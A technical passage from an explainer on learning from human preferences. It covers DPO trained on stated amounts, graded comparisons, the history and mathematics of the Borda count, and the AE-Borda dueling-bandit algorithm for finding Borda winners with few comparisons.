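An amount of 5 therefore pulls the two rewards 5 points apart, whether or not all raters would have agreed on the choice. Replacing the rewards with DPO's log-ratios gives a version that trains the policy directly. Whitfill and Slocum proved that, with enough data and accurate amounts, their method always finds the best reachable model.

Five labellers, a mix of students and freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgements on pairs of replies from two public datasets. They reported that naming an amount made each item take 6–10% longer. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained by ordinary DPO. Part of this advantage arises because ordinary DPO doesn't use the amounts in training, so it can't learn their typical size. Even amounts made up at random around some typical value would probably have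 produced an advantage.

A better test is whether the amounts lead to the right choice of model. Whitfill and Slocum set up pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, few enough for a labeller to judge the two models as a whole. The first row of the table gives the results. The other rows come from training Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the full dataset.

| Test | DPO on comparisons | DPO on amounts |
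|---|---|---|
| Favours the model that the labeller prefers (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favours the better reply in held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with pairs weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |
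| MMLU, a test of knowledge | 56.7% | 56.4% |

The experiment with three prompts is the most convincing. The two methods favoured different models in only 48 of the 401 cases, and in those the method using amounts was right far more often. Plain comparisons were still enough five times out of six. The advantage may be somewhat overstated, because Whitfill and Slocum tried several set-ups in a pilot and expanded one that looked promising.

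The results for the trained chatbots are much weaker. Over all held-out pairs, both methods were barely better than chance. The other rows show the gains on substance and losses on style that the theory predicts, but the results depend heavily on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, training on amounts favoured the better reply in 65% of pairs and ordinary DPO in 50%. With β at 0.25, both favoured it in only 34%. The rise on Arena-Hard is large in relative terms, but both models lost at least 94% of the time, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error.

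In a simulation where an existing reward model supplied exact strengths, training on strengths produced about 50% more reward than training on comparisons. After 2,000 steps, it had passed the level that ordinary DPO reached after 14,000. Strength is clearly useful when it is known exactly, so the value of asking people for it depends on how accurately they report it.

### Are the amounts meaningful and comparable?

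No money changed hands, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no major difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Exaggeration would be harmless if everyone exaggerated everything by the same factor, since that only changes k, but it would distort training if people exaggerated more for improvements that sound important.

The method also assumes that $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1. This is plausible for small sums, but the price a labeller puts on a reply that prevents a poisoning also depends on how much money the labeller has. Labellers were pricing answers to strangers' questions, about which they may have had no settled view. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), raters' answers range from stable preferences, through weak ones that the task helps to create, to responses with no preference behind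 them. A labeller who has to enter a number will enter one in any of these cases, and researchers do not yet have tools to tell which case it is.

Comparing amounts between people is harder still. One labeller may think in cents and another in hundreds of dollars, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. They justify this by saying that multiplying the reward function by a constant changes nothing. But that is true only if the same constant applies to the whole reward function, and here each labeller's share of the data gets a different one. Suppose one labeller saw mostly medical questions and gave amounts with a standard deviation of $20, while another saw mostly poems and gave amounts with a standard deviation of $2. After the division, a $20 medical correction counts as much as a $2 improvement to a poem, which is the mistake that collecting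 amounts was supposed to prevent.

If all labellers see a similar mix of prompts, the division is less harmful. It then requires only that they care equally about good replies on average. Even this can't be checked with the training data, because each item went to a single labeller. On a small separate set that several people judged, labellers agreed about 67% of the time, slightly less than the 73% among InstructGPT's contractors. The dataset also combines amounts of money with amounts expressed as multiples of a reference improvement.

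In the successful experiment with three prompts, the same labeller supplied the amounts and judged the models, so none of these difficulties between people arose. The experiment is good evidence that amounts capture one person's priorities, but it provides no evidence that amounts from different people can be pooled.

### Graded comparisons

Developers can also ask raters how strong their preference is. In a *graded comparison*, the rater says whether the winner is slightly better, better or much better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected such judgements at the chip company NVIDIA for pairs of replies that raters had also scored for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Three to five people compared each pair, and they had to choose a winner unless both replies were unusable.

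Scores also left out information. Among pairs whose replies had equal helpfulness scores, raters still consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to capture many differences that people notice when they see two replies together.

There are two simple ways to use the grades in training. With m set to 1, 2 or 3 for the three grades, they change the comparison loss to

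margin loss = −log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) − m )

scaled loss = −m × log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) )

where w and l are again the winning and losing replies. Suppose the rewards are currently 2 points apart, which gives an ordinary loss of 0.13. If the rater said "much better", the margin loss is 1.31, because the model now has to put the replies more than 3 points apart to get a low loss. The scaled loss is 0.38, as if the same comparison appeared in the data three times.

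Wang and colleagues compared these methods with training on scores. They used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two replies higher:

| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Comparisons without grades | 91.5 |
| Graded comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Graded comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Scores, then graded comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
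| The same, with the last change to the network extrapolated further | 94.1 |

The gap between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to favour either format. The combination seems to have worked because of the grades, since following the scores with ungraded comparisons lowered the result to 92.7. The final model ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench in October 2024. RewardBench checks only the order of two replies, so it can't show whether any of these models had learned the right strengths of preference.

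Setting m to 1, 2 and 3 is arbitrary. It implies that no improvement matters more than three times as much as another, but Whitfill and Slocum's medical correction was worth 500 times as much as a change in wording. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learn the boundaries between grades from the data. If training places these boundaries at reward gaps of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, then for a gap of 2 the most likely answer is "better", at 35%, and "much better" has a probability of 27%.

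On 448 held-out comparisons, this method predicted the grade to within one step 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best alternative. It also made 35% fewer errors on RewardBench than plain Bradley–Terry, and its errors were 87% smaller on average. The errors may be smaller partly because the rewards are smaller, since the method includes a penalty that keeps the boundaries, and with them the rewards, from growing. Its best version came first in 7 of 12 benchmark tests against the other ways of using grades.

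Learned boundaries are still the same for every prompt. The method therefore treats "much better" as equally important for a spelling correction and a dose correction, which is right only if raters use the words that way. Raters also have trouble agreeing on grades. In HelpSteer2-Preference, their raw agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.88 after Wang and colleagues removed outlying answers and the pairs on which raters were split. This cleaning also removes close calls, the pairs where choice frequencies are most informative about strength of preference.

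The meaning of a grade can also vary with who recruits the raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 graded comparisons from more than 6,400 people, gathered through two contractors. One contractor's raters chose "better" most often, while the other's grades clustered around a tie. The contractors may have trained their raters differently, or the prompts may have differed in difficulty.

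The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) describes research on feedback of this kind as still fragmented. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few papers to directly compare different signs of preference strength. Its method ranks comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce that ranking, so it doesn't need a measure of how much stronger one preference is than another. With raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" as the sign of strength, the method scored 0.6 points higher than Bradley–Terry on a newer version of RewardBench, a difference that could easily be chance.

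Response times, which Sawarni and colleagues had found useful in theory and in experiments with images, did not help. The rating task included extra questions, which may have hidden any relationship between response speed and strength of preference. Agreement among the four people who had judged each pair helped most, raising the score by 3 points. But agreement measures how often people choose each option, so it would still rank the spelling correction and the dose correction equally.

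## The Borda count and the Borda function

Developers who have only comparisons can still score each reply by its average probability of beating the alternatives, called its *Borda score*. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how strongly people prefer one reply to another, or assuming anything about the rewards behind their choices. The name comes from a centuries-old voting rule.

### Borda's voting rule

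In a *Borda count*, every voter ranks all the candidates. On each ballot, a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below them, and whoever has the most points in total wins. With three candidates, first place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. With n candidates, first place is worth n − 1 points.

Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman and lawyer, proposed the rule in 1433–34 as a way for the princes of the Holy Roman Empire to elect their future emperor. Hägele and Pukelsheim describe the procedure in *The Church, the Councils, & Reform* (Christianson, Izbicki and Bellitto, 2008). Each elector would receive identical paper slips, with one candidate's name on each, and number the candidates from 1 for the worst up to the highest number for the best. Nicholas wanted the vote to be secret because electors had a reputation for corrupt deals. According to McLean, Lorrey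 and Colomer, in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, he remarked that his method took account of every comparison between candidates that an elector could make.

Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer, arrived at the rule independently and presented it to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770. In *On elections by ballot* (1784), Borda objected to elections in which people vote only for their favourite. He imagined 21 voters who give three candidates 8, 7 and 6 votes. The first candidate wins, although the other 13 voters all put that candidate last. A Borda count gives the three candidates 16, 21 and 26 points, which reverses the order. Borda gave 1 point for a last place instead of 0, which adds one point per voter to each total and gives 37, 42 and 47, as Barnett explains in *The French Connection*. The Academy later used the rule for its own elections, but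 a biographical note, *Jean-Charles de Borda*, reports that the Academy had dropped it by 1800, apparently under Napoleon's influence.

Borda thought of the points as amounts of merit. If a voter ranks three candidates, he argued, we have no reason to think that the middle one is closer to the top than to the bottom, so we should count the two gaps as equal. He also gave each place the same value on every voter's ballot. These are strong assumptions. Someone who ranks the right dose of a medicine first, the right dose with a spelling mistake second and a dangerous dose last would see the second gap as much larger than the first. But Borda also showed that the points have another meaning, which depends on neither assumption.

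### Points as pairwise wins

Suppose five raters rank three replies to the same prompt, A, B and C. Three raters rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Reply A gets 2 points from each of the first three raters and nothing from the other two, for a total of 6. Reply B gets 1 point from each of the first three and 2 from each of the other two, for a total of 7. Reply C gets 1 point from each of the last two raters, for a total of 2.

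Now suppose the same five people compare the replies two at a time. The table shows how many of them choose the row's reply over the column's.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total wins | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 | 0.7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | 0.2 |

The total wins equal the points. A reply's points on a ballot are the number of replies below it, and each of those is a comparison that the reply would win with that rater. Adding up these wins ballot by ballot gives the Borda count. Adding up the same wins rival by rival gives the totals in the table. If W(a, b) is the number of raters who prefer a to b, then

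points(a) = sum of W(a, b) over all rivals b

With N raters and n replies, each reply takes part in N × (n − 1) comparisons. Dividing the points by this number gives

Borda score of a = points(a) / ( N × (n − 1) ) = average of W(a, b)/N over all rivals b

Here W(a, b)/N is the share of raters who prefer a to b, which is the probability that a rater picked at random prefers a to b. In the example, each reply takes part in 5 × 2 = 10 comparisons, so the scores are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

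Reply B is the *Borda winner*, the action with the highest Borda score, even though three of the five raters prefer A to B and three of the five prefer A to C. (Voting theorists call A the *Condorcet winner*, and many of them think it should win.) B scores higher than A because it loses to A by one rater and beats C unanimously, while A beats B and C by only one rater each.

Borda calculated how large a majority has to be to rule out such a result. The worst case for a candidate is that every voter who doesn't rank them first ranks them last, while a single rival comes first or second on every ballot. The candidate then needs more than two-thirds of the first places to win the Borda count if there are three candidates, and more than three-quarters if there are four. The five raters' rankings are an example of this worst case, and A falls just short of the threshold with 60% of the first places.

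Borda recommended ranked ballots over pairwise votes for practical reasons. Ten candidates would require 45 separate votes, but each voter can rank ten names on one ballot. For chatbots, comparisons are more practical, because people can compare two replies to a prompt but can't rank all the possible ones. Since points and pairwise wins are equivalent, developers can estimate Borda scores from comparisons alone, and different raters can judge different pairs.

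### The contextual Borda function

Mehta, Neopane and colleagues (2023), in *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits*, extended the idea to systems that have to act in many contexts. They built on a version for a single context that Xu and colleagues had introduced in 2020. If f(x, a, b) is the win probability of action a against action b in context x, their *contextual Borda function* is

f_r(x, a) = average of f(x, a, b) over actions b drawn uniformly from all the actions

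The subscript r is there because the win probabilities in the paper come from a reward function r. The average doesn't need a reward function, so we can also calculate it for the five raters, whose choices came from two different rankings.

Because b can be any of the actions, a sometimes has to compete against itself. The difference in reward is then zero, so a wins half the time. Ballots contain no such comparisons. If S is the average over rivals only, then with n actions

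score including the comparison with itself = ( (n − 1) × S + ½ ) / n

This moves every score the same fraction of the way towards ½, which is one third when there are three actions. The scores of A, B and C become 0.57, 0.63 and 0.30, and their order stays the same. The fraction is the same for every action only because the opponents are drawn uniformly. With 1,000 actions the change is negligible, since a score of 0.7 becomes 0.6998.

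The table shows both versions for the three replies about the landlord keeping a deposit, calculated using the win probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model predicts from their rewards.

| Reply | Reward | Borda score, rivals only | Borda score, including itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: sets out the steps | 3 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| b: correct but vague | 1 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| c: only recommends a lawyer | 0 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

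These scores apply to only one prompt. If somebody has just been arrested, recommending a lawyer may be the best reply, and the same reply could score 0.9. The Borda function has a separate set of scores for each context, and a policy that follows it picks the Borda winner in each one. As with rewards, a reply that scores higher on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a reply that scores lower on another.

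Averaging over all possible actions works for a short list of options. Mehta and colleagues point out that it doesn't suit language models, because a random string of text is usually gibberish and would lose to any real reply. Developers have to draw the opponents from a narrower distribution, such as the replies a particular model tends to produce.

### Average ratings, majority victories and Bradley–Terry scores

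Several other methods produce one number per option, and their results can differ from the Borda count's. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4. The table shows their grades, with the candidates renamed P, Q and R, and three ways of adding them up.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
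| Voter 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Voter 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Voter 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average grade | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Borda points | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Majority victories | 1 | 0 | 2 |

P wins by *average rating*, because the first two voters put P ahead of R by 3 grades and 2 grades, which outweighs the smaller leads that the other three give R. The Borda count measures these gaps in places on the ballot. Voters 1 and 2 each put P two places above R, while the others put R ahead by one, two and one places, so P and R tie. If another candidate drops out and voters keep the same standards, a candidate's average grade stays the same, but their Borda points usually change because they depend on who else is on the ballot.

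The last row of the table shows *Copeland's rule*, which counts the rivals that a candidate beats by a majority. R wins because three of the five voters prefer R to P and three prefer R to Q. The mathematician Arthur Copeland advocated the rule in 1951, but the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull had described it in the thirteenth century. In Llull's method, electors vote on every pair of candidates and put a mark next to the winner's name, or next to both names if they tie. An election with 16 candidates, one of his own examples, requires 120 votes. Nicholas of Cusa knew Llull's work on elections, and McLean and colleagues believe that he rejected Llull's method deliberately.

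Copeland's rule ignores the size of each majority. For the five raters, it gives A two victories, B one and C none, so A wins. B's unanimous victory over C counts for no more than A's victory over C by one rater. When majorities are this small, one rater can also change the winner. If one of the three raters who rank the replies A, B, C swapped A and B, B would beat A and win with two victories to A's one. The Borda scores would change by only 0.1 each, to 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B.

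A fitted *Bradley–Terry score* is an estimate of reward, so unlike a Borda score it has no upper or lower limit. It can mislead when no single reward function explains the raters' choices. Suppose one rater ranks three replies A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, which wrongly implies that raters are evenly split on every pair. The Borda scores are also all equal, at 0.5, but they are correct, because each reply wins half of its comparisons overall.

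However, the Bradley–Terry model can fill in missing comparisons. Without such a model, estimating a reply's Borda score requires comparing the reply with all of its rivals, or with a representative sample of them.

### What a score of 0.7 means

B's score of 0.7 means that a randomly chosen rater has a 70% chance of preferring B to a randomly chosen rival. The score doesn't measure how many raters put B first, which only two of the five did, or how often B beats a particular rival. B beats A 40% of the time and C 100% of the time, but a reply that beat each rival 70% of the time would have the same score.

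The Borda score also doesn't measure a reply's value. B's score is 3.5 times C's, but B could be slightly or vastly better than C, because the score depends only on how often raters choose each reply. Even when choices reflect the size of the reward, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the Borda score compresses large differences. If the reward of the best reply about the deposit doubled from 3 to 6, its score would rise only from 0.92 to just over 0.99.

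The scores in any context average exactly 0.5, because whenever one action wins a comparison, another loses it. If a developer improved a chatbot and then calculated Borda scores among its new replies, the average would still be 0.5. The improvement would be visible only if the old replies were among the opponents.

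## When the highest Borda score is also the highest reward

In the landlord example, the Borda scores put the three replies in the same order as their rewards. This always happens when one reward function explains all the raters' choices in a context, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Mehta and colleagues treat the result as clear from the definition of their Borda function. The proof takes only a few lines and shows what the result depends on.

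### Why the two rankings agree

Take one context x and draw the opponents b from any distribution, as long as it is the same one for every action. If each win probability is ρ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), then

Borda score of a = average of ρ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) over opponents b

The only thing on the right that depends on a is its reward. The score is therefore g( r(x, a) ), where

g(t) = average of ρ( t − r(x, b) ) over opponents b

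When t rises, the difference t − r(x, b) rises for every opponent b. Because ρ is strictly increasing, every term in the average rises too, and so does g. An action with a higher reward therefore always has a higher Borda score, so the action with the highest Borda score also has the highest reward.

The proof works for any distribution of opponents, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the score with that generality. Drawing opponents from a language model's own replies, instead of uniformly from all strings of text, changes the scores but not their order.

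A similar result holds when raters choose from more than two options. *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (2022) scores each item by its probability of being chosen from a random set of options that includes it. These scores rank items by utility if a rater perceives each item's utility with independent noise from a continuous distribution over all real numbers, such as the Gumbel or normal distribution.

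### What the proof assumes

One reward function has to account for every choice. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an exact test for whether preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. It must be possible to assign each action a positive strength so that the odds of action a beating action b equal the ratio of a's strength to b's. The preferences of the five raters who ranked replies A, B and C fail this test, and no other link function would fit them either. Three of the five prefer A to B, so A would need the higher reward, but B has the higher Borda score, so by the proof B would need it.

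Data can also pass the test for the wrong reason. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model always fits if a developer draws the winning replies from one source, such as a strong model, and independently draws the losing replies from another, such as a weak model. The reward of a reply is then the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the strong model is to produce it than the weak one. A reply that the strong model produces five times as often gets a reward of about 1.6, even if the only reason is that it contains a phrase the strong model uses often. The proof shows that the Borda winner has the highest reward under whatever reward function explains the choices, which may not be the one the developer intended.

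The reply with the highest reward may also miss the highest Borda score if the link function differs between pairs. Suppose replies a, b and c have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but a is long and technical, so raters find it hard to judge. They choose a over b 55% of the time and a over c 60% of the time. Replies b and c are short, and raters choose b over c 95% of the time. The majority prefers the higher-reward reply in every pair, yet b has a Borda score of 0.70 and a only 0.58. The link can differ between opponents without causing this problem, as long as a reply with a higher reward always wins more often against the same opponent.

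The link must also be strictly increasing. If raters never made mistakes and all the opponents were gibberish, all sensible replies would score 1, even if their rewards differed.

Finally, every action has to be compared with the same opponents. If a developer compares an excellent reply only with an equally good one, it wins 50% of the time, while a mediocre reply compared only with a slightly worse one might win 73%. Leaving out each action's comparison with itself breaks this rule, but it doesn't change the ranking when all opponents are weighted equally.

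### Gaps in reward and gaps in score

The function g preserves the order of the rewards but not the distances between them. If the top reward among the three replies about the deposit rises from 3 to 10, the replies' scores against one another change from 0.92, 0.43 and 0.16 to 0.9999, 0.37 and 0.13. The best reply's lead over the second grows from 2 to 9 in reward, but only from 0.49 to 0.63 in score.

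This happens because win probabilities *saturate*. Once an action wins nearly every comparison, improving it further can hardly add any wins. With the logistic link, a small improvement d raises a win probability p by about p × (1 − p) × d. The table shows the effect of one extra point of reward at different starting positions.

| Lead over the opponent in reward | Win probability | Gain from one more point |
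|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.150 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The Borda score also saturates at the bottom. A reply 5 points worse than its opponent wins 0.7% of the time and a reply 10 points worse wins 0.005%, so the score barely distinguishes a bad reply from a disastrous one.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, saw win rates saturate while rewards still differed widely. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model in place of human raters. One version learned from comparisons between two of its own current replies, and another from comparisons between a current reply and one from the starting model. After two rounds, both beat the starting model in about 87% of comparisons, but their average rewards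 were −3.35 and −4.09, respectively. After three rounds, the win rates were 91% and 89%, less than 2 points apart, but the average rewards were apparently −0.02 and −2.63. (The paper's table swaps these two rewards, which conflicts with its text and its main results.)

### How much reward a near-winner can lose

Estimates of Borda scores always contain some error, so a developer may end up with an action whose score is only close to the best. The proof doesn't reveal how much reward this costs. Mehta and colleagues therefore add an assumption, number 4.2 in their paper, that some constant L₁ satisfies

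best reward in x − r(x, a) ≤ L₁ × ( best Borda score in x − Borda score of a )

for every context x and every action a. If L₁ is 6, an action whose score is within 0.01 of the best can lose at most 0.06 in reward.

We can calculate the smallest possible constant L₁ for the replies about the deposit, using scores that include each reply's comparison with itself, as Mehta and colleagues define them. Choosing b instead of a lowers the reward by 2 and the Borda score by 0.33, a ratio of 6.1. Choosing c instead of a gives a ratio of 5.9, so L₁ has to be at least 6.1. If a's reward is 10, L₁ has to be at least 21.

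The constant L₁ becomes far larger when the best actions are all much better than their opponents. Suppose two replies have rewards of 11 and 10 and every opponent has a reward of 0. The Borda scores of the two replies differ by only 0.00003, so L₁ has to be about 35,000. Drawing opponents uniformly from all the replies lowers L₁, because the two good replies sometimes face each other. But if there are also 998 poor replies, they rarely do, and L₁ still has to be about 2,000.

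The assumption needs a positive lower limit on the link function's slope. Mehta and colleagues write that it holds if the function's Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on its slope, is at least 1/L₁. This can't be quite right, because a function with a steep section can be almost flat elsewhere. The logistic and Gaussian curves have a positive lower limit only if the rewards are bounded. For logistic comparisons with rewards that differ by at most R, an L₁ of about e^R + 2 is enough, which is about 22 when R is 3 and 22,000 when R is 10.

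Mehta and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward that their method loses in the worst context after T comparisons. The bound is proportional to L₁/√T, apart from a term that grows slowly for common kinds of reward function. If the constant L₁ is ten times as large, the same guarantee takes roughly a hundred times as many comparisons.

Chen and colleagues found that better opponents remove the exponential growth. If an action's reward is no more than 1 point above the opponent's, the reward lost is at most 20R times the win probability lost. They therefore periodically replace the opponent with an improved policy during training.

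### When contexts compete

If a policy can choose freely in every context, only the order of the actions matters, and reward and Borda score give the same order. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the policy with the highest average reward also has the highest win rate against any opponent. Maximising Borda scores therefore differs from maximising reward only if one of the premises fails or something stops the policy from taking the best action in every context. The usual obstacle is a limit that all contexts share, either on the network's capacity or on how far the policy can move from the reference policy.

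Suppose a developer can raise a model's reward either by 10 points on one prompt or by 1 point on each of three other prompts. The changed model is compared with the current one, and their replies are equally good except where the developer has made an improvement.

| | Total reward gained | Total win probability gained |
|---|---|---|
| One improvement worth 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Three improvements worth 1 each | 3 | 3 × 0.23 = 0.69 |

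A developer who maximises reward chooses the single large improvement, while one who maximises win rate chooses the three small ones. The small ones raise the average win rate over the four prompts from 50% to 67%, and the large one raises it to 62.5%. Unlike in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, the comparisons here contain enough information to choose by reward, because a developer who knows the link is logistic could calculate every gap in reward from the win probabilities. Zhang and Ranganath point out that average reward is, up to a constant, the average log-odds of winning. The first developer is therefore averaging the log-odds, and the second is averaging the probabilities themselves.

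The penalty for leaving the reference policy has a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues note that a higher Borda score still means a larger proportional increase in probability, but the size of the increase depends on the gaps between scores. In the earlier example, training on rewards with a β of 1 gave replies a, b and c probabilities of 71%, 24% and 5%. Win rates are smaller than the rewards they replace, but training on them with β reduced to 0.25 gives probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, almost the same as before.

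Now suppose a's reward is 10. A policy trained on rewards chooses a with probability 99.96%, while one trained on win rates chooses a with probability only 80% and the vague reply b with probability 16%. A lower β would correct the second policy on this prompt but push it too far on the others.

A constraint can separate the two goals even within one context. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three actions whose rewards are 0, 2.20 and 0.69. Without a constraint, the policy would always choose the second action, but in the example it must choose the first twice as often as the second. Mixing those two actions gives the highest average reward, 0.73. Always choosing the third action gives 0.69 but beats the mixture 50.5% of the time.

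In problems with many steps, such as controlling a robot, each choice affects which situations arise later, so doing better in one situation can mean doing worse in another. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximising preference is equivalent to maximising reward if the difference in reward itself measures the strength of preference. The equivalence no longer holds when the logistic function compresses that difference.

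Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) want this compression. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* considers two replies that beat a good reference reply 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw rewards favours the second by an extra factor of 10, although people would hardly notice the difference and the reward model may be wrong about it. Training on the logarithm of the win probability reduces the factor to 1.01, so training focuses more on prompts with poor replies. The logarithm also still separates bad replies from disastrous ones, whereas the win probability itself is close to zero for both.

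In their experiments, this transformation produced higher win rates than raw rewards for models that had moved equally far from their starting point. But counting wins favours a method that doesn't pursue very high rewards. The choice of scale may also matter less in practice than in theory. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on win probabilities, their logarithms and their log-odds, and none of the three was consistently best. How well each run minimised its training loss predicted the results better than the choice of scale did. They too measured success by win rate, so their tests could not detect a drop in reward.

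## Finding the Borda winner with few comparisons

Borda scores are averages of win probabilities, and a developer who pays for every comparison wants to estimate them from as few as possible. Machine learning researchers study this task as a *dueling bandit* problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one action and sees a noisy reward. In the dueling version, which Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims introduced in 2009, the learner picks two actions and sees only which one wins. In the contextual version, the learner also sees a context, such as a prompt.

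Many algorithms for this problem assume that one action beats every other, or that each action has an underlying utility. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) points out that both assumptions can fail when preferences form a cycle, and that recent work has turned to the Borda winner instead. A highest Borda score always exists, and Borda scores are easy to sample.

### From pairs to single actions

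In the example of five raters who ranked replies A, B and C, we can sample B's score by tossing a coin to choose A or C as the opponent, then asking a randomly chosen rater to compare B with it. B wins this comparison with probability 0.7, which is its Borda score. The result is a one-bit sample of the score and is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average. In *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023) call this the "Borda reduction trick". It turns a problem about pairs into an ordinary bandit problem about single actions, for which good algorithms already exist.

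The saving is large when there are many actions. A hundred replies form 4,950 pairs, and measuring each pair's win probability with a standard error of 0.05 takes up to 495,000 comparisons. Measuring each reply's Borda score to the same precision takes at most 10,000, or about two per pair.

A learner can save more comparisons by dropping replies that are clearly behind. Separating B from C by two standard errors takes only about 6 comparisons for each, while separating B from A takes about 180. But the learner has to keep using C as an opponent after dropping it as a candidate. If it compared only A and B from then on, A would win 60% of the time and look like the better reply.

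### AE-Borda step by step

Mehta and colleagues built an algorithm called AE-Borda (AE stands for active exploration) on this reduction. It is meant for a developer who first collects comparisons and then deploys a policy. As they explained in their first version of the method, such a developer doesn't care how good the replies are during labelling, and can choose the prompts as well as the replies. The algorithm aims to find a policy that loses little reward even in its worst context.

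AE-Borda starts with some random comparisons and then repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the Borda score of every action in every context. The algorithm uses *kernel ridge regression*, which predicts a score from the results for similar contexts and actions. It also measures how uncertain each prediction is, and so provides an upper and a lower bound for each score.
2. Choose the context in which the best achievable score is least certain, which is the one with the largest value of

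   gap(x) = highest upper bound in x − highest lower bound in x

3. In that context, choose the action with the highest upper bound. This is the *optimistic* action, the one that could turn out to be best.
4. Draw an opponent uniformly from all the actions and ask a rater which of the two is better.
5. Add the result to the data.

When the budget runs out, the algorithm returns a cautious policy. In each context, this policy picks the action with the highest lower bound recorded at any point.

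Suppose the algorithm has reached the following estimates for two prompts, one about the landlord and one from somebody who has just been arrested.

| Prompt | Reply | Estimated score | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Sets out the steps | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Deposit | Recommends a lawyer | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Arrest | Sets out the steps | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Arrest | Recommends a lawyer | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

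The gap is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 for the deposit and 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35 for the arrest, so AE-Borda selects the arrest. It tests the reply that recommends a lawyer, because that reply has the higher upper bound. The least certain score in the table is for recommending a lawyer about the deposit, but more data on it would not help, because even its upper bound is below the other reply's lower bound.

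Mehta and colleagues tested AE-Borda on ten random reward functions with one-dimensional contexts and actions. Each run used 500 simulated comparisons, the first 25 of them random. In both the median and the worst context, AE-Borda lost less reward than a method that chose everything at random and a method that chose contexts at random and actions optimistically.

### What the guarantee promises

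For a run of T comparisons, Mehta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

reward lost in the worst context ≤ constant × (L₁/√T) × ( B + Φ_T × √log(1/δ) )

Here the constant L₁ converts a loss in Borda score into a loss in reward, and B bounds how irregular the reward and Borda functions can be. Φ_T, the *maximum information gain*, measures the most that T observations could reveal about the function, and is larger for more complicated functions.

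The proof first shows that if all the true scores lie within their bounds, the cautious policy's loss of Borda score in any context is at most that context's gap. AE-Borda always queries the context with the largest gap, so its gap limits the loss in every context. That gap is no larger than the distance between the bounds of the action being tested. These distances shrink on average in proportion to 1/√T, apart from the factors B and Φ_T.

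Only the conversion from Borda score to reward requires a single reward function, because it relies on the action with the highest Borda score also having the highest reward. The rest of the proof needs unbiased samples and a smooth Borda function. So when raters disagree in ways no reward function can explain, AE-Borda still finds a policy with nearly the highest Borda scores.

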